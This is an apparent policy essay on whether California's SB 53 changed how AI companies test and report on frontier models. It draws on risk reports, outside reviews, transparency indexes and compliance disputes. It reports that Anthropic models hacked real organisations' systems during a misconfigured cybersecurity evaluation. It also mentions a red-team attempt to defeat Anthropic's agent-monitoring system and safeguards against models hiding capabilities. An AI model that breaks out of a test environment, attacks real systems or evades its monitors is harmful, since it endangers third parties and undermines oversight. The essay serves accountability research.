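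Anthropic has also changed the standard. From March 2025, its policy had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Version 3.4 has no such threshold, and the nearest one applies only if a model replaces the whole research staff or AI progress accelerates dramatically. Even if employees became convinced that AI could do a junior researcher's job, that alone would not trigger outside review.

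Anthropic improved its evidence on automated research after METR criticised it, roughly as METR had recommended. But it would have needed new tests anyway, because its models had become too capable for the old ones. Anthropic could make the effect of reviews much easier to judge by listing, in each risk report, the last reviewer's recommendations and what it did about each.

### A higher risk rating and a late discovery

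The August report is also the first real test of Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier without an automatic pause. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, was impressed by how many mistakes the company chose to reveal. They included training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and giving AI agents unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

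These disclosures fit the prediction, but other explanations are possible. The incidents made a "very low" rating hard to defend, whatever the policy required. There are also no clear boundaries between the ratings, and Anthropic maintained that its main arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

In those incidents, Anthropic's models hacked real websites during the company's own tests. Rep. Casar's office (2026), citing the company's reply to a congressman's questions, wrote that the first occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started to review its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then Anthropic had published one company-wide risk report and was preparing the next, which described the company as of July 15.

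A rival's public disclosure apparently led Anthropic, within two days, to read its test records closely enough to find these incidents, which preparing risk reports had not done. This is stronger evidence that companies learn from each other's disclosures than that they learn from writing their own. It also suggests that incident disclosures can improve testing faster than periodic reports, at least when another company has made the same mistake.

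Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. An employee of METR, an outside organization, did try to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. That exercise tested a safeguard directly but didn't test the company's reasoning, as a review of the report would have.

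### Reviews involving other companies

METR has also written a public report itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence about the companies' controls. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public version. METR stated that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

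This arrangement avoids one weakness of the earlier reviews, in which Anthropic chose the claims in its case and the reviewer mostly responded to them. METR could choose its own questions and apply them to four companies at once. But participation was voluntary, so a company that disliked the result could decline to take part again.

Other developers have opened individual assessments to outsiders, as Google DeepMind did with its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which provides independent evidence about the model but does not check OpenAI's own case for its safety. In its June 2026 progress report, METR mentions reviews of company risk assessments but names only Anthropic's. Researchers would need to follow another developer through several reports and reviews to learn whether Anthropic's response to criticism is typical.

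## Comparisons of AI safety reports before and after the laws

Anyone can compare the documents that companies publish, without the company permission that reviewers need to see unpublished evidence. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so researchers could score reports from before and after that date by the same standard. Higher scores for the later reports would show that companies were describing their tests better, though they might still be running the same tests.

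### Safety reports in 2025

Before the law, companies decided for themselves whether to publish a report and how much to reveal about a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 that were chosen for being among the most detailed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to score.

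They used *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard they had helped write. Its 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a real danger, its design and grading, the elicitation, the results, a comparison with human performance, and the company's interpretation. Two of the three analysts scored most of the tests independently, then all three settled any disagreements. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

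OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. If each company had copied the best practice of the other two, it would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. None of the reports met the other seven, such as giving full details of elicitation or stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

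Missing details in a safety report can hide a dangerous improvement in a model. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as its earlier model o1. It had used a version in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote the report, so OpenAI may not have deliberately chosen an easy test.

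Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed eight companies' biological tests and found that most, apart from public benchmarks, were too opaque for outsiders to judge their quality. It noted that companies may withhold details to avoid helping attackers.

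*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Some of that fall may come from the method, because the researchers rewrote many indicators, added companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But the new companies can't explain all of it, because scores also fell by between 2 and 37 points for six companies the researchers had assessed in 2024. Most of the indicators have nothing to do with safety testing, so the total score is a poor guide to how well a company tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually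 disclosed some risk evaluations but not enough about their methods for outsiders to repeat the evaluations.

These studies leave the trend before SB 53 unclear. The index shows companies becoming less open, while Reed and colleagues had the impression that safety reports were becoming more detailed. If reports improved in 2026, SB 53 may have caused the improvement, or an earlier trend may have continued.

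### Revisions to safety frameworks

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for reports issued in 2026. The most direct comparison from before and after the laws concerns the frameworks in which companies promise how they will test. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn from each company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement, which commitment had changed and in what direction.

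Across eight revisions that came with an account of what changed, companies did not mention 64 percent of the material changes specifically. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed counts as disclosure. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to announce these changes than to announce a strengthening.

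In the three framework revisions before January 2026, 60 percent of material changes were silent, compared with 67 percent in the five afterwards. But the companies differed between the two periods, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in both. Anthropic's share of silent changes rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. For the two companies combined, the share barely changed, from 61 to 63 percent.

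Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in general terms, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than the 30 percent one. Anthropic's revisions also come from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so they may not show how the company treats a document it is legally required to follow.

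Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. It lists the changes made in four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list. The law requires a company to justify a material change, but not to list what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list.

Vaguer wording in a danger threshold gives a company more freedom to decide what counts as dangerous after it has seen its test results. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds once depended partly on whether a model could speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the "2x" and referred only to "historical rates", while Google DeepMind described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

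### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest assessment of companies' safety practices since SB 53 took effect. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | Winter 2025, overall | Summer 2026, overall | Summer 2026, risk assessment |
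|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The overall grades did not improve after the law took effect, but they are a poor test of the law's impact. They combine six subjects, including military use of AI and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer, and for the first time gave reviewers a summary of the American state laws, which may have raised their expectations. xAI's grade fell to an F, and this was the first time it had not returned the company survey.

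The risk assessment grade is more relevant because it covers the dangers a company tests for, how it elicits its models' capabilities, its trials with human participants, and outside testing and review. However, the elicitation indicator measures how openly a company describes its methods, so it gets little credit for any good methods it keeps secret. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

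Outside testers' own reports can show more about how independent the testing was. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological knowledge and reported that it had access for about a week, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It also reported that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the tests, so they did not interfere with the search for that knowledge.

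*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, is mainly a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' confidential summaries. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares the language of reports from GPT-4's to Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark, but most of its examples predate SB 53.

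Together these assessments address all five features of a good test, but only through what companies and testers choose to write down.

| Feature | What assessors can judge from documents | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which dangers a company reports testing for (AI Safety Index) and what each chemical or biological test is meant to detect (STREAM) | Tests the company ran but left out |
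| Elicitation | How fully the company describes its methods (STREAM, AI Safety Index) | Whether better methods would have found more |
| Sample size and uncertainty | The number of questions and runs, and the margin of error (STREAM) | Whether the company added or dropped runs after seeing results |
| Independence | Whether outsiders tested the model (both indexes) and for how long (SecureBio) | Whether they softened their findings to be invited back |
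| Effect on decisions | Promised thresholds and consequences (Zhu) and results that would change the conclusion (STREAM) | Whether a result ever delayed a launch |

### Disputes over compliance

Published frameworks let outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or hiding what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

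OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the safety report released with the model, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), that high cybersecurity risk alone doesn't trigger the extra safeguards. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a framework does little to restrain a release if the company can explain what the framework means in the document that announces the release. The dispute was also about safeguards, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had tested the model well.

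California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active on other laws than on SB 53, the AI reporting law. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability programme, but the xAI investigation concerned sexual images made without consent. He opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September and sued the company in November. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, lists consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law among his concerns for the wider industry, but not SB 53. Companies may therefore worry more about general laws with a long history of enforcement than about SB 53.

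These cases began with an outside complaint or an incident because SB 53 doesn't provide for routine checks. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, quotes a warning from the expert report that inspired the law: "transparency alone is insufficient." The criticism is fair when applied to testing, because the Midas Project could compare two public documents but couldn't have noticed a badly run test that neither mentioned.

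### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

A fault of this kind led to the hacking incidents that Anthropic discovered in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a closed test environment. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided it. In six test runs, the earliest in April, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

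OpenAI's disclosure of its own escape, not SB 53, prompted Anthropic to search its records, though Anthropic might eventually have found the fault anyway. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified the three incidents by the day after it started. The two organisations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

No published report had shown the fault, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it. The system card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved, included results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, but readers could not learn from it that some of Anthropic's test machines were online. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, its joint highest grade, based on evidence collected before Anthropic's fault was detected. The index also gives credit for outside testing, although this mistake arose between Anthropic and its outside partner, Irregular.

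An auditor with full access could easily have missed it too. Only about one run in 23,500 led to one of the incidents, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. Reading a random fifth of the runs, as the checkers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, would have raised the chance to 74 percent (1 − 0.8^6), but the auditor would have had to read more than 28,000 runs. Checking the network connections before the tests began would have been much easier, and Anthropic acknowledges that this, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped.

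OpenAI may also have had more test data than its staff could read. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent on August 4, quotes an account attributed to four people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The account is anonymous and second-hand, but it suggests that a report could list more tests while the company understood less about each.

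Anthropic first stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, on the day the review began. It then promised to monitor test transcripts more widely, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also reports a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. These steps should make the tests safer to run and reveal when one hasn't run as intended, but they don't show that Anthropic now tests for more dangers or tries harder to elicit them.

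### Other explanations for a change in 2026

If AI safety reports improve after January 2026, the law is only one possible cause. Models have become much more capable, so companies have more dangerous abilities to describe and more reason to test for them. The attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations would have alarmed developers even without a reporting law. The European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, within weeks of the disclosure of those attacks.

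Customers may also influence how open companies are. In Wan and colleagues' index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. A bank choosing an AI supplier can ask for test results before it signs a contract, which an ordinary user can't do. IBM and Writer, two of the top three companies in the index, may have been answering such requests long before SB 53.

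The law may also have had little left to change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did. Companies that already had system cards and frameworks could comply partly by continuing as before. SB 53 also took effect three months after it was signed, so some changes it caused may appear in documents from late 2025, before the law applied. Anthropic's compliance framework dates from that period.

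### How to separate the law's effect

Researchers could start by scoring every major report from 2025 and 2026 with the same version of STREAM, extended to cover cybersecurity and loss of control. They should hide each report's date from the scorers as far as possible. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of improvement.

| Explanation | Where reports should improve most | When |
|---|---|---|
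| SB 53 | Items that California requires, such as the role of outside evaluators | Around January 2026 |
| Summer incidents | Cybersecurity tests and the security of test environments | From late July 2026 |
| European enforcement | Items that only the European Code covers, such as the standard of elicitation | From August 2026 |
| Stronger models | Tests of whichever abilities have grown | When a much more capable model comes out |
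| Customer pressure | Companies that sell mainly to businesses | Gradually |

The best way to measure SB 53's effect would be to compare the items it requires with other items in the same reports. Suppose the share of required items that companies fully described rose from 60 percent in 2025 to 80 percent in early 2026, while the share of other items rose from 30 to 40 percent. Stronger models or general alarm could have raised both shares, so researchers would attribute only the extra 10-point rise in the required items to the law. This estimate would be too low if companies that had to write more about one item improved the whole report, and too high if they cut details from the optional sections to make room for the required ones.

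An outside team would have to repeat some of the tests to find out whether the tests themselves had improved. It could test models released in 2025 and 2026 with the same time and tools, then compare its best scores with those the developer reported. If the developer's scores were 15 points too low for the 2025 models and only 5 for the 2026 models, its elicitation would probably have improved. The tests would have to be hard enough that neither model came close to the maximum score, or the gap would shrink for that reason alone. SecureBio's retest of o1 and o3 shows that such comparisons are feasible.

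The small number of companies will still limit what anyone can conclude. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight large developers. If the law had no effect and each of eight companies were equally likely to improve or decline, six or more would improve about 14 percent of the time. Even improvement at seven of the eight would be weaker evidence than it seems, because these companies copy one another and react to the same news.

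A study of the logs would add much more detail, since each developer runs thousands of tests. But researchers would need logs from both 2025 and 2026, which only the developers can supply, if they have kept them.
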